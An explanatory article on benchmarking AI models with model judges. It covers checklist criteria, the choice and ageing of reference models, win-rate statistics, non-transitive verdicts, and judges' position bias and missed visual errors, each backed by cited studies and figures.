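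The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, agreed with the students on every criterion for only 32.8 percent of the requests. On single criteria, it agreed with them about 70 percent of the time, and each request had 3.3 criteria on average. If its errors were independent, it would match them on every criterion for roughly 30 percent of requests, so the low figure is about what its error rate on single criteria would produce. Guessing by coin toss would match them on every criterion for about 10 percent of requests, and a few of the small open models did no better.

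A judge can choose the right winner without getting every criterion right, since one wrong mark in four often leaves the result unchanged. Judges' tendency to favour the same answer on every criterion is more worrying. For 206 of the requests, the students preferred different answers on different criteria. For 73 of these, o4-mini picked the same answer on every criterion, even though it considered each one separately. In such cases, a detailed checklist records a single judgement several times.

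Xiong and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by discarding pairs on which three strong models agreed about the overall winner and mostly keeping pairs on which the criteria conflicted. Accuracy on ordinary pairs should therefore be higher. The models they tested also date from 2025 or earlier. Their criteria were general, and a specific question like "Does the answer mention the tofu?" is probably easier to mark than "Which answer has fewer factual errors?", but their results don't cover such specific questions.

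People do not fully agree on individual criteria either. On the open-ended requests, the students' agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.72, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then compared the models only with judgements on which all three annotators agreed, or on which two agreed and the third saw a tie. Across nine criteria from this test and a companion set of reasoning tasks, the best commercial models tended to be more accurate where the students agreed more, with a correlation of 0.73. This suggests that some criteria are vague. Before using a checklist, a designer could have a few people mark the same answers with it and rewrite any item on which they often disagree.

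### Whether checklists improve the verdicts

Ge and colleagues ran the most direct test on image tasks. They had four students judge 252 pairs of answers and compared the students' majority decisions with GPT-4-Turbo's. Agreement was 82.8 percent without checklists and 88.0 percent with them.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. The judge matched the students on 154 of 186 pairs without checklists and 147 of 167 with them. The percentage rose because fewer pairs counted, presumably because the paper left out more undecided ones. If the checklists made the judge decline to choose on difficult pairs, this alone could raise the percentage. Two of the paper's tables also conflict on agreement with the individual students. One shows it rising for all four when the judge has the checklists, and the other shows it falling for all four, by about 2 to 4 percentage points.

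The same researchers tested GPT-4 as a judge that could not see the images. Checklists raised agreement from 75.4 to 81.2 percent when the judge had only a list of detected objects. With a detailed caption instead, agreement went from 81.2 to 80.5 percent, and with both it barely changed. Checklists may help mainly by supplying facts about the image that the judge lacks. This would fit the example of the financial table, though the differences are small for a test of this size.

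Outside image tasks, *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges* (Mohammadkhani and Beigy, 2025) tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on choosing between two text answers. The model wrote a checklist for each answer, responded to the items it rated most important, and then gave one overall verdict. Its accuracy averaged 77 percent on reasoning questions in 11 languages, compared with 64 percent without the method. On chats in seven languages, accuracy rose only from 72 to 75 percent, and in German it fell from 75 to 60 percent.

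Mohammadkhani and Beigy took the figures for the model without checklists from another team's paper, and their method also includes machine translation and a summarisation step. The checklists may therefore account for only part of the gain. A 7-billion-parameter model also has more room for improvement than the leading models that usually serve as judges. Together, these studies give good reason to write down facts the judge might get wrong, but only weak support for long lists of general qualities such as clarity and engagement, which a strong judge would probably consider anyway.

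### Who writes the items

People who know the task usually write the best checklist items, but even they need several attempts. The volunteers who wrote the MLLM-Bench checklists reviewed each other's work in three rounds. They revised 133 of the 420 task checklists in the first round, 56 in the second and 24 in the third. An experienced evaluator then inspected every task again.

Checklists reviewed in this way can still contain mistakes. Volunteers and experts also checked the Creation-MMBench lists, but two of its tasks show errors. One task asks for a two-day plan in London for travellers who don't like churches. One item on its checklist requires the plan to avoid all church-related attractions, and the next requires at least one sight from a list that includes Westminster Cathedral. A plan could satisfy both by choosing the Tower of London, but one that included the cathedral could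 gain a point on the second item and lose one on the first. In another task, the assistant must turn the steps of hand-washing into a children's song, and the checklist gives the second step as "get soup". The word should be "soap", but a judge that marks each item literally might not read it that way.

At Scale AI, a contributor wrote the task and an ideal answer, reviewers checked that answer, specialised contributors wrote the yes/no questions, and independent annotators audited the result. Only 758 of 1,200 tasks passed, and problems with the questions' specificity were a common reason for rejection. The company still says that its questions could be considerably better and that writers need extensive training.

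Ge and colleagues released only the images and requests to keep developers from training on the checklists. As a result, the public can't spot checklist items like the one about the cathedral.

AI models can draft checklist questions much faster than people. For MULTIVERSE, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted about 22,000 questions, which the researchers then reviewed by hand. GPT-4o also wrote the original conversations and judged the answers, and it came first among the 18 models tested, less than two points ahead of Qwen2.5-VL-72B. GPT-4o was a strong model at the time, so its first place doesn't prove that the test favoured it. But a checklist drafted by a model will tend to cover what that model would have included in its own answer, which favours answers written in the same way. The usual human review wouldn't remove this advantage, because each question can be reasonable on its own.

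Drafting from several models' answers reduces the influence of any one of them. Zheng and colleagues collected answers from five models by different developers and discarded the harmful ones. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, broke the remaining answers down into yes/no questions and merged them into one list, with 18 questions per request on average. A separate model removed questions that could help someone cause harm. The judge then marked each question separately, so its position in the list could not affect the mark. But a merged list includes every point from the remaining answers, which is more than any user needs. An answer that picks out the three most useful points will score badly against one that mentions fifteen.

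### Style and unexpected merits

Some checklist items reward one style of answer, no matter who wrote the items. One criterion for a marketing task in Creation-MMBench is whether the advertising copy creates "a sense of urgency or desire to purchase", which could count against a quiet, witty advertisement that sells just as well. Another, from the task's list of visual facts, is whether the text contains the slogan "Bright eyes start here" or something similar. A model that invents a better slogan could therefore lose points, even though the benchmark tests creativity.

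An item belongs on the checklist if it covers something the user asked for or would be harmed without. The London travellers asked for a schedule and background information about the sights, so the checklist can fairly include both. If an item only reflects what its writer would have done, the designer can delete it or reword it in terms of its purpose. For example, "Would this make the intended reader want the product?" allows for more kinds of good answer than a question about urgency.

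Even a fair list can't cover everything. Suppose Answer A in the café example had also mentioned a line on the board saying the kitchen closes in ten minutes. This might be the most useful sentence in either answer, but no item covers it, so A's total stays at three. The list would also miss unexpected faults, such as recommending a side dish that isn't on the board. A judge giving an overall verdict can take both into account. A designer who prefers to count items can add an open question about any other serious merit or error, require the judge to quote the relevant words, and limit how many points that question can add or remove.

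It also helps to use both methods on a trial set of answers and read the cases where they disagree. A disagreement may reveal a missing item, a poor weight or a mistake by the judge, and a person can usually tell which. The trial answers should come from several models, because a list revised using only one model's answers will fit that model best. If the designer changes the list later, the judge has to mark every model's answers again.

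## Choosing the reference model

After preparing the tasks and checklists, the designer has to choose a reference model, whose answers will be compared with those of the tested models. The right choice depends on whether the win rate is meant to show how a model compares with one particular product or to rank many models.

A company whose staff use GPT-4o, for example, may want to know whether a cheaper open model would serve them as well. The natural reference is the version of GPT-4o they use, because a comparison with any other model wouldn't answer that question. If the open model wins 30 percent of the tasks and ties on 20 percent, the staff would probably prefer GPT-4o's answer about half the time.

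A leading proprietary model may be a poor reference for ranking much weaker models. Suppose two open models are each compared with a much stronger proprietary model on 500 tasks, and one wins 20 while the other wins 26. Both are clearly far behind the proprietary model, but their order depends on a handful of tasks, even if one gave much better answers than the other on hundreds of the tasks that both lost. A reference that each model beats about half the time would show the difference between them more clearly.

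### Strong and weak references

In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested how much the reference affects a ranking, using only text tasks. Twenty-two models answered the 750 tasks of Arena-Hard-v2.0: 500 difficult user requests, such as programming and mathematics problems, and 250 creative writing requests. Five open models acted as judges, and each compared all 231 pairs of models on every task, making 173,250 comparisons per judge and 866,250 in total. The researchers could then compare the ranking that each model would have produced as the only reference with the ranking from all the pairs.

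They measured agreement with Kendall's tau. To calculate it, one counts the pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. These are some of the results with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge:

| Reference model | Agreement with the all-pairs ranking | Pairs in the opposite order, out of 231 |
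|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | .957 | 5 |
| o3 Mini | .948 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | .913 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | .827 | 20 |
| o3 | .818 | 21 |

Gemma 3 27B, a middling model in this group, was the best reference. OpenAI's o3, the strongest model, was the worst, and Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest, was almost as bad. The paper's summary table gives slightly different figures for this judge (.983 for the best reference and .844 for the worst), but the gap is the same.

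The case against very strong references is solid, because o3 was the worst reference with all five judges. The evidence against weak ones is more mixed, since Llama 4 Maverick was a better reference than average with two of the judges. However, the models' ranks also varied by judge, so Maverick may not have been among the weakest models with those two. Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the test with 11 models on AlpacaEval, an older set of 805 text instructions. Falcon 40B, an old open model, was the worst reference, with 11 of the 55 pairs of models ranked in the wrong order. A preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, apparently AlpacaEval's own reference, led to 6 errors, and Mixtral 8x22B led to 1.

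The all-pairs ranking is the fullest record of one judge's preferences, but the judge can be wrong about the models. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the all-pairs ranking put about 75 percent of pairs in the same order as the user votes on Chatbot Arena. Its rankings from single references agreed with the votes on 66 to 79 percent of pairs, and o3 was again the worst reference.

The researchers conclude that the choice of reference matters about as much as the choice of judge. Changing the judge moved the all-pairs ranking's agreement with user votes by up to .181 on Kendall's scale, and changing the reference moved it by .181 to .305, depending on the judge. This comparison somewhat favours their conclusion, because the best and worst of 22 references will tend to be further apart than the best and worst of five judges. Designers still usually put much more effort into picking the judge.

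### Why a very strong reference separates models poorly

On about 500 of the 750 tasks, the answer from o3, the reference model, beat every other model's answer. Those tasks added nothing to the differences between the models' win rates, but the designer still had to pay for the verdicts. A very weak reference also makes models hard to tell apart, because nearly all of them beat it.

A short calculation shows why the middle is best. Suppose a share p of the tested models beats the reference on some task and the rest lose. If we pick two of the models at random, the chance that their verdicts differ is about:

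2p(1 − p)

If the judge only names a winner, a task separates two models when one beats the reference and the other doesn't. The share of pairs separated is 50 percent when half of the models beat the reference, 18 percent when a tenth do, and zero when none do. So even an ideal reference separates only half of the pairs on any one task.

Grading each comparison on a scale helps distinguish models that both lose to the reference but by different margins. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a five-step scale and counted how often two models received different verdicts on the same task. The verdicts differed 45.5 percent of the time with o3 as the reference, 50.9 percent with Llama 4 Maverick and 61.1 percent with o3 Mini. A plain win rate discards the margins, so only about a third of the tasks could affect the order of the other models when o3 was the reference.

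References with a higher share generally gave better rankings, but the relationship was loose. Gemma 3 27B gave the best ranking, though a dozen other references had a higher share than its 57.8 percent. Rankings from single references typically improved with more tasks, and with about 600 they agreed with user votes almost as well, on average, as the all-pairs ranking did. The ranking from o3 was still far worse with all 750 tasks. The researchers calculate that 750 tasks are too few to separate close rivals reliably with any of these references.

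They give different advice for different uses:

- If there is one model with which all the others should naturally be compared, use it as the reference and draw no conclusions about other pairs of models. When a new training method is compared with a similar existing one, for example, this is the newly trained model.
- With up to three models, compare every pair. This takes no more verdicts than comparing all three with an outside reference.
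- With more models but only a few comparisons of interest, run just those comparisons.
- To rank four or more models, consult existing leaderboards and avoid the strongest and weakest models as references. Test the candidates on a small sample, then publish the share of verdicts that differed along with the results.

The sample can be as small as ten tasks. With that many tasks and at least three models, the estimated shares had a correlation of more than .86 with those from the full test, and they reliably identified the worst references. The advice concerns a model's rank among the models being tested, not its general quality. If the tested models are all leading products, the best reference will also be a leading product.

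### Evidence from image tasks

The reasoning about wasted verdicts also applies to image tasks, but the effect on the ranking may be larger or smaller. In ProBench, Yang and colleagues ranked the models they tested on the 500 hardest single-exchange tasks, using three references: the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the open model Pixtral-12B. The rankings had an average Spearman correlation of .983, and the researchers describe their method as robust to the choice of reference.

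That number can't be compared directly with the .957 for Gemma, because it is a Spearman correlation and the .957 is a Kendall's tau. Spearman's correlation is based on how far each model moves between two rankings, and it is usually higher than Kendall's tau for the same data. A Spearman correlation of .983 typically goes with a tau of about .9, close to the average for a single reference in the text study. A correlation that high is also compatible with many small changes in rank. If the first of 24 models swapped places with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, the correlation would still be .990.

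The models in ProBench also differ widely in strength, with win rates from 3.5 to 66 percent, so most of the order is easy to get right. All three references came from the top eight of the 24 models, so the test didn't include a weak one. The test is good evidence that a ranking of very unequal models stays the same when one fairly strong reference replaces another, but it gives little evidence about whether two close rivals would keep their order.

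In *CapArena*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) built CapArena-Auto, an automatic test of detailed image descriptions with 600 photographs and three references of different strengths: GPT-4o, CogVLM2-19B and MiniCPM-V2.6-8B. They used three to reduce the noise and bias that a single reference could introduce. GPT-4o was also the judge, with a human-written description to help it. A win counts as +1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, and the published scores run from −100 to +100.

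| Tested model | Against GPT-4o | Against CogVLM2 | Against MiniCPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +29.0 | +61.0 | +78.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −14.0 | +30.0 | +48.5 |
| InternVL2-26B | −38.5 | +20.0 | +57.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | −86.0 | −49.5 | −10.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | −92.0 | −53.5 | −57.0 |

These scores fit the explanation from the text study. With GPT-4o as the reference, the strong models Gemini 1.5 Pro and InternVL2-26B are 67.5 points apart, but the two weak models at the bottom of the table are only 6 points apart. With MiniCPM as the reference, the gap between the strong models shrinks to 21 points and the gap between the weak ones grows to 46.5.

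Changing the reference model can also change how the other models rank. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads InternVL2-26B by 24.5 points when the reference is GPT-4o but trails it by 9 when the reference is MiniCPM. When graduate students compared the two models' descriptions directly, they preferred InternVL2-26B's in 52 percent of 63 comparisons, so the two are probably close. Chance may explain part of the reversal. The scores come in half-point steps, which suggests that each reference model was used on only 200 of the photographs, and a 9-point difference is small for a sample of that size.

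Averaging over the three references gave a ranking of 14 models that had a Spearman correlation of .943 with the students' ranking. This is a strong result, but it may not be due to using three references. The correlations calculated from the published scores for each reference alone are .934 for GPT-4o, .934 for CogVLM2 and .952 for MiniCPM. Any of the three would have done about as well as the average for these 14 models, which range from very weak to very strong.

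In the text study, adding references brought the ranking closer to the all-pairs ranking and made it less dependent on which references were used. But replacing the strongest model with a single randomly chosen reference improved agreement more (from .82 to .92) than then adding more references did. Several references are therefore most useful when the tested models vary so much that no single reference can separate both the strong and the weak ones. The score against each reference is worth publishing too, since few readers could interpret an average over GPT-4o and two less familiar models.

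### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Ranking models by their results against one reference relies on preferences being transitive: if A beats the reference and the reference beats B, then A should beat B. Judges don't always behave this way. Suppose three answers about a photograph differ in accuracy, detail and writing:

| | Accuracy | Detail | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | best | middle | worst |
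| Answer B | middle | worst | best |
| Answer C | worst | best | middle |

A judge might compare answers on accuracy, detail and writing, and prefer whichever is better on two of the three. That judge can choose A over B for its accuracy and detail, B over C for its accuracy and writing, and C over A for its detail and writing. Each verdict is reasonable, but together they don't produce a ranking. If A is the reference answer, C wins and B loses, although B beats C when the judge compares them directly.

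*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a judge's verdicts are non-transitive on the text instructions of AlpacaEval. The judge compared every pair of models within four groups of three, in both orders. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the verdicts were non-transitive on 4.0 to 8.5 percent of the instructions, and the rate was highest in the group whose three models were similar in strength. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21 to 23 percent in every group. Tossing a coin for each pair would give non-transitive verdicts 25 percent of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than chance.

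Position bias explains part of the problem. Reversing the order of the answers changed at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three preferences for over 96 percent of the instructions. But GPT-4-Turbo also produced some circular preferences on instructions where the order made no difference, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the way it weighs the answers' qualities. Judging each pair in both orders instead of one random order reduced GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitive verdicts by 17 to 44 percent. Giving the judge a checklist reduced them slightly, while asking it to reason step by step or allowing ties increased them.

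Most of these contradictions cancel out over a whole test. When Xu and colleagues compared 20 models in every pairing, with GPT-4-Turbo judging in both orders, they found no case in which one model beat a second overall, the second beat a third, and the third beat the first. The win rates were still slightly inconsistent. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o split their comparisons evenly, and GPT-4o won 68 percent against Claude 3 Opus. With consistent win rates, GPT-4-Turbo would also have won 68 percent against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72 percent.

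Small differences like this are enough to reorder close models. Xu and colleagues made 20 rankings, one with each model as the reference, and only 4 of the 20 models kept the same rank in all of them. On average, 61 percent of the models had the same rank in any two rankings. These figures understate how stable the rankings are, because they count a move from seventh to eighth the same as a fall to last place. But they do mean that a designer shouldn't make much of a one-place lead measured with a single reference.

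Comparing every pair of models avoids dependence on one reference, and Xu and colleagues found that it brought the ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's user votes. After a correction for answer length, the Spearman correlation rose from .950 to .964 and Kendall's tau from .821 to .863. This modest gain requires many more comparisons, as 20 models need 190 sets instead of 19. Xu and colleagues also tested a design with fewer comparisons, in which a new model first faces an opponent from the middle of the ranking and then opponents progressively closer to its own level. This design takes about five sets of comparisons to place a new model among 20, and its rankings were nearly as good as those from all pairs.

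### How a reference ages

A reference model becomes less suitable as other models improve. When Lu and colleagues released WildVision-Bench in 2024, Claude-3-Sonnet was a sensible choice for ranking the models of the day. It came ninth of 22 models in their user votes, and win rates against it ranged from 7.8 percent for InstructBLIP-7B to 80.6 percent for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's result showed that the best models were already becoming much stronger than the reference. By 2026, even small open models were well ahead of Claude-3-Sonnet.

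Once models win nearly every comparison, further progress barely raises their win rate. Suppose an improvement doubles a model's ratio of wins to losses. On a set of 500 tasks, a model that used to win 50 percent now wins 67 percent, a gain of about 83 tasks. The same improvement takes a model from 95 percent to 97.4 percent, a gain of only about 12 tasks, which is easy to mistake for noise.

The first Arena-Hard, a text test, used a version of GPT-4 from March 2023 as its reference. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, a table of results for 72 models, lists OpenAI's o1-mini from September 2024 first, with an average verdict of .79 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models in third, fourth and fifth place are within .002 of each other. The test could still separate models in the middle of the table, but by then the leading models were well above the reference.

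A famous model can also become more useful as a reference for a while as it ages. When it leads the field, it is too strong to be useful for ranking the others, but a year or so later it may be in the middle, and people will still know its name. It loses its value as a target sooner than its value for ranking, since customers rarely care whether a new model beats a product they have stopped using.

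### Fixing the version, the settings and the answers

A product's name isn't enough to identify a reference model, because developers release different versions under the same name. In ProBench, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o won only 45 percent of English tasks against the May version, and about the same share of longer conversations. The differences were larger within some fields. Yang and colleagues' ratings imply that the August version would win about 34 percent of perception tasks and 59 percent of mathematics tasks. The August version also wrote shorter answers, averaging 374 tokens compared with the May version's 491.

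The choice of version can determine whether a model appears to tie with GPT-4o or beat it. Gemini 1.5 Pro won 50.6 percent against the May version, practically a draw, but the same ratings imply that it would win about 56 percent against the August version. A developer could truthfully report either result as a comparison with GPT-4o, so a report needs to give the full version name, such as gpt-4o-2024-05-13.

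The reference model's settings also matter. A limit on answer length can cut the model off mid-sentence, and a hidden instruction to be brief changes the style of all its answers. If the software shrinks the images, the model may be unable to read small print. Many models also choose their words partly at random, so the same request can produce better or worse answers on different runs. Yang and colleagues reduced this variation by having every model always pick the most probable next token.

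This doesn't guarantee identical results from a commercial service. Xu and colleagues set their judge to the least random setting and still ran every comparison twice in each order, because the service's output varied. The reliable solution is to run the reference model once and compare every tested model with the same stored answers. Otherwise, a model tested in June may face better or worse answers than one tested in January. Before testing any models, the designer should check the stored answers for technical failures, such as empty or cut-off text. The designer should keep the model's actual mistakes, since replacing weak answers would mean the tested models are no longer compared with the real product.

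Publishing the reference model's stored answers lets other people check the verdicts and try another judge. If the tested models' answers are public too, they can also try another reference. Xu and colleagues could compare 20 models in every pairing because AlpacaEval had published all the models' answers, so they only had to pay for the judging. Stored answers also remain usable after the developer withdraws the model. But they don't cover new tasks, so a test that regularly refreshes its tasks will eventually need a new reference.

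### What happens when the reference changes

Scores from before and after a change of reference model are not comparable, even if the tasks, the judge and the tested models stay the same. *MemRole* (2026), a study of text models that play fictional characters, compared the same five models with GPT-4o and GPT-5, using DeepSeek-V3.2 as the judge.

| Tested model | Win rate against GPT-4o | Win rate against GPT-5 | Drop in points |
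|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 61.5% | 54.0% | 7.5 |
| MemRole-32B | 56.5% | 49.0% | 7.5 |
| HER-RL | 46.5% | 38.5% | 8.0 |
| MemRole-8B | 46.0% | 41.0% | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 38.0% | 29.5% | 8.5 |

MemRole-32B scored lower because its opponent was stronger, but someone who saw only its figures might think the model had become worse. Subtracting a fixed number of points would not make the two columns comparable, because the drops range from 5 to 8.5 points. HER-RL and MemRole-8B also swap places, although they were only half a point apart against GPT-4o.

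Converting the odds works better. If preferences were perfectly consistent, replacing the reference would multiply every model's odds of winning by the same number. Multiplying each model's odds of beating GPT-4o by 0.74, the average ratio for the five models, gives win rates within 2.5 points of those measured against GPT-5. This is accurate enough to continue a rough trend line, but not to compare models with similar win rates, since the converted figures still put HER-RL ahead of MemRole-8B.

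The safest way to change the reference is to use the old and new ones side by side for a while. The designer tests a range of old and new models against each reference, publishes both sets of results and starts a new series under a new name. If the old models' answers were saved, the judge can compare them with the new reference's answers without rerunning the old models. The old scores can then stay unchanged, labelled with the reference used to produce them.

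## Choosing and testing the judge

The judge compares each pair of answers and picks the better one. Most designs use an AI model as the judge, because people are slow and expensive, and then check a sample of its verdicts against people's. This check needs care because a judge that agrees with people most of the time can still produce a misleading win rate if its mistakes mostly favour one side.

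### The options and what they cost

People who know the subject are usually the best judges, but they cost the most. When Yang and colleagues had six people check a sample of ProBench verdicts, each comparison took about 90 seconds. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) reports that the professional annotators of its test set were paid $85 an hour. At that speed and rate, a verdict costs just over $2, so having three people judge 500 pairs would cost about $3,200 for each model tested.

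Ordinary users vote for free, and only they know what they wanted from their requests. In 102 days, visitors to WildVision-Arena cast 8,076 votes on more than 20 models. But because users vote on their own requests, a benchmark designer can't have them compare every model on the same tasks. They may also miss errors in subjects they know little about.

A leading proprietary model is the usual judge for a fixed set of tasks. It returns a verdict in seconds, and the designer can give it the same instructions for every pair of responses. The main practical risk is that the developer withdraws the judge, after which nobody can add models to the ranking on equal terms.

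An open model avoids that risk, and a designer can train it to judge. Yang and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate GPT-4o's verdicts and reasons. The Elo ratings it produced typically differed from GPT-4o's by about 33 points, which would shift the win rate between two evenly matched models by about 5 percentage points. The trained model is cheap to run but presumably copies GPT-4o's biases too.

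Other trained judges have had mixed results. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) presents a judge trained to penalise answers that contradict the image, which agreed with people better than two other open judges did. But in *Lost in Translation*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that LLaVA-Critic-7B, an open model trained specifically to judge answers about images, picked the better of two answers only 49.5 percent of the time, no better than chance. Hu and colleagues suspect that trained judges are less accurate on answers from models newer than those in their training data.

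The last option is a panel of several models, which multiplies the cost and helps only if the members make different mistakes. Hu and colleagues instead asked the same judge for up to nine verdicts on each pair and took the majority. This raised the accuracy of the GPT and Gemini models by about one percentage point and didn't help the Qwen3-VL models. A designer who can afford extra verdicts should therefore get them from different models.

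### How to test a judge

To test an AI judge, the designer has people judge a random sample of answer pairs, with the models' names hidden and the order shuffled, and counts how often the AI judge reaches the same verdict. At least two people should judge each pair independently, because how often they agree with each other shows how much agreement to expect from the AI judge. The sample should include models of similar strength, since almost any judge can tell a very good answer from a very bad one. With 300 pairs, an agreement rate of 80 percent has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points.

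The treatment of ties makes a large difference. Lu and colleagues compared GPT-4V's verdicts with users' votes on WildVision-Arena, where voters could choose either answer, call a tie or say that both answers were bad. GPT-4V matched the voters 57 percent of the time across all four options and 78 percent of the time on clear wins. Some of this difference arises because a judge with only two options is more often right by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

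κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Even after the correction, GPT-4V agreed with voters much more on clear wins (a kappa of .56) than across all four options (.34). It often disagreed with them about ties, and it sometimes failed to identify cases where both answers were bad. More than a quarter of the votes fell into those two categories, and a test on clear wins alone leaves them out.

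Lu and colleagues also had two experts judge 100 samples. The experts agreed with the voters 72.5 percent of the time, with a kappa of .59. Together, these figures imply a chance agreement of about a third, which fits a choice among three or four options rather than two. The fair comparison is therefore probably with GPT-4V's kappa of .34, which is well below the experts', rather than with its .56. Lu and colleagues report that GPT-4o, the model that eventually judged WildVision-Bench, agreed with people better than GPT-4V did.

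Agreement alone doesn't show how the judge affects the win rate. Suppose people prefer the tested model's answer on 150 of 300 pairs, and the judge agrees with them on 240 pairs, or 80 percent. If the judge favours each model in 30 of the other 60 pairs, the win rate from its verdicts is 50 percent, the same as from the people's. If it favours the reference model in 50 of them and the tested model in 10, the win rate from its verdicts is about 37 percent. The win rate is therefore worth calculating twice on the sample, once from the people's verdicts and once from the judge's.

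Mistakes that favour neither model also matter, because they pull every win rate towards 50 percent. Leaving ties aside, suppose people prefer the tested model on a share w of the tasks, and the judge picks the answer they prefer on a share a of the pairs, whichever model wrote it. The judge's win rate is then:

w × a + (1 − w) × (1 − a)

A weak judge makes models look more alike than they are. If the judge is right 80 percent of the time, a model that people prefer on 80 percent of tasks gets a win rate of only 68 percent.

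### Agreement on Creation-MMBench and ProBench

Fang and colleagues tested three possible judges for Creation-MMBench on 102 tasks, two of each type. Four volunteers compared GPT-4o's answers with those of Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2-VL-72B and MiniCPM-o-2.6. The researchers counted a judge's verdict as consistent with the volunteers' if it was within one step of their average on the five-step scale.

| Judge | Consistent with people, one order | Consistent with people, both orders |
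|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 78.7% | 86.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 90.6% |
| GPT-4o | 88.9% | 92.1% |

Each volunteer gave one verdict per pair and agreed with the average of the other three between 79 and 88 percent of the time. With one verdict per pair, GPT-4o is only about a percentage point above the best volunteer. Its 92.1 percent comes from averaging two verdicts on each pair, so it isn't directly comparable to the volunteers' figures.

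The measure is also lenient. If the volunteers' average verdict is "better" and the judge calls a tie, that counts as consistent. A judge that called every pair a tie would fail only when the volunteers' average was more extreme than "worse" or "better". On the full benchmark, ties made up 67 percent of GPT-4o's verdicts on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 50 percent of those on Qwen2-VL-72B. The 92.1 percent is good evidence that GPT-4o rarely contradicts people outright, but it doesn't show how often GPT-4o and the volunteers pick the same winner.

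Yang and colleagues report 79.9 percent agreement between GPT-4o and people on a random sample of 300 ProBench comparisons. They don't explain whether verdicts one step apart counted as agreement. They call the six annotators experts in the main text but only volunteers in the appendix, and expertise matters for questions about subjects like breast imaging. They also don't report how often the annotators agreed with each other, so it's hard to tell whether 79.9 percent is close to the best any judge could do.

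### Position bias and showing both orders

People seem to have little position bias, at least on WildVision-Arena, where voters chose the answer on the left 2,932 times and the one on the right 2,839 times. AI judges vary a great deal in how biased they are. Laskar and colleagues showed judges each pair of answers in both orders and measured the difference in accuracy. On a set of varied requests about images, two open models, Qwen3-VL-4B and Qwen3-VL-8B, had almost the same average accuracy, about 62 percent. But the order of the answers changed the larger model's accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points, while the smaller model's fell by 36 points, from roughly 80 percent in one order to roughly 44 percent in the other.

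*Becoming Experienced Judges* (2025) uses a stricter measure, "pair accuracy", which counts a verdict as correct only if the judge picks the better answer in both orders. Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy was about 44 percent in its worse order, so its pair accuracy could not be higher than that. On questions about charts, however, order changed the same model's accuracy by less than one point. Designers therefore need to measure position bias on the tasks they plan to use and not rely on a figure from another test.

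The simplest remedy for position bias is to show each pair once, in random order. The bias then favours neither model on average, but it still adds noise. Showing each pair in both orders doubles the number of verdicts and reveals which ones depend on the order. If the judge picks whichever answer comes first both times, it has no stable preference, and the designer can treat the pair as undecided or average the two verdicts.

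In Fang and colleagues' test, using both orders brought all three judges closer to the volunteers, by 3.3 percentage points for GPT-4o, 5.4 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 8.0 for Gemini 2.0 Pro. Some of this gain may come from averaging two verdicts, which softens extreme ones even if the judge has no position bias. Asking each judge twice in the same order would have shown how much. Hu and colleagues found small gains from repeating verdicts, which suggests that most of the gain here comes from changing the order.

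A judge may be more consistent when it compares two answers at a time than when it picks the best of many models' answers at once. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (2026) tested five open models as judges of generated images. Adding images that the judge rated below both leading candidates often changed which candidate won, in 22 to 31 percentage points more cases than random variation would explain. The judges were steadier when they saw one pair at a time in both orders.

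### Visual errors that judges miss

An AI judge has to read the image as well as the answers, and it can misread the image just as a tested model can. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges notice errors planted in good answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 600 requests about images and then wrote altered versions of its answers, for example changing a dalmatian to a labrador or growth of 15 percent to 12 percent. People checked the alterations and kept those that were subtle but deserved a lower score. The judges were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B.

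When the judges scored one answer at a time, the error left the score unchanged in 25 to 48 percent of cases, depending on the judge and its instructions. When they compared the good and altered answers side by side, they failed to pick the good one in 12 to 23 percent of cases. When they scored the altered answer with a good answer as a guide, they failed in 15 to 22 percent of cases. Khan and colleagues conclude that pairwise comparison is the most reliable of the three formats, which supports the basic design of a win rate.

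The pairwise figures probably understate how often judges miss errors in real comparisons. The two answers in this test were nearly identical, so the judge could find the error by looking for the difference. Two models' answers to the same request usually differ in almost every sentence, so an error doesn't stand out. The failure rate in practice may be closer to the rate for scoring single answers.

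The judges also penalized harmless alterations, such as paraphrases. They should have called the altered answers as good as the originals, but in the pairwise format they preferred the original in roughly 77 to 88 percent of these cases. A narrow win may therefore reflect a difference that no user would care about.

Raising the reasoning setting or choosing a better-known model doesn't reliably solve these problems. More reasoning before the verdict generally made pairwise judging slightly worse. Claude Opus 4.6 often ranks high on general leaderboards, but it missed more errors than Gemini 3.1 Pro in pairwise judging. Khan and colleagues recommend testing a judge on the tasks it will be used for, and adding human review where small visual details matter.

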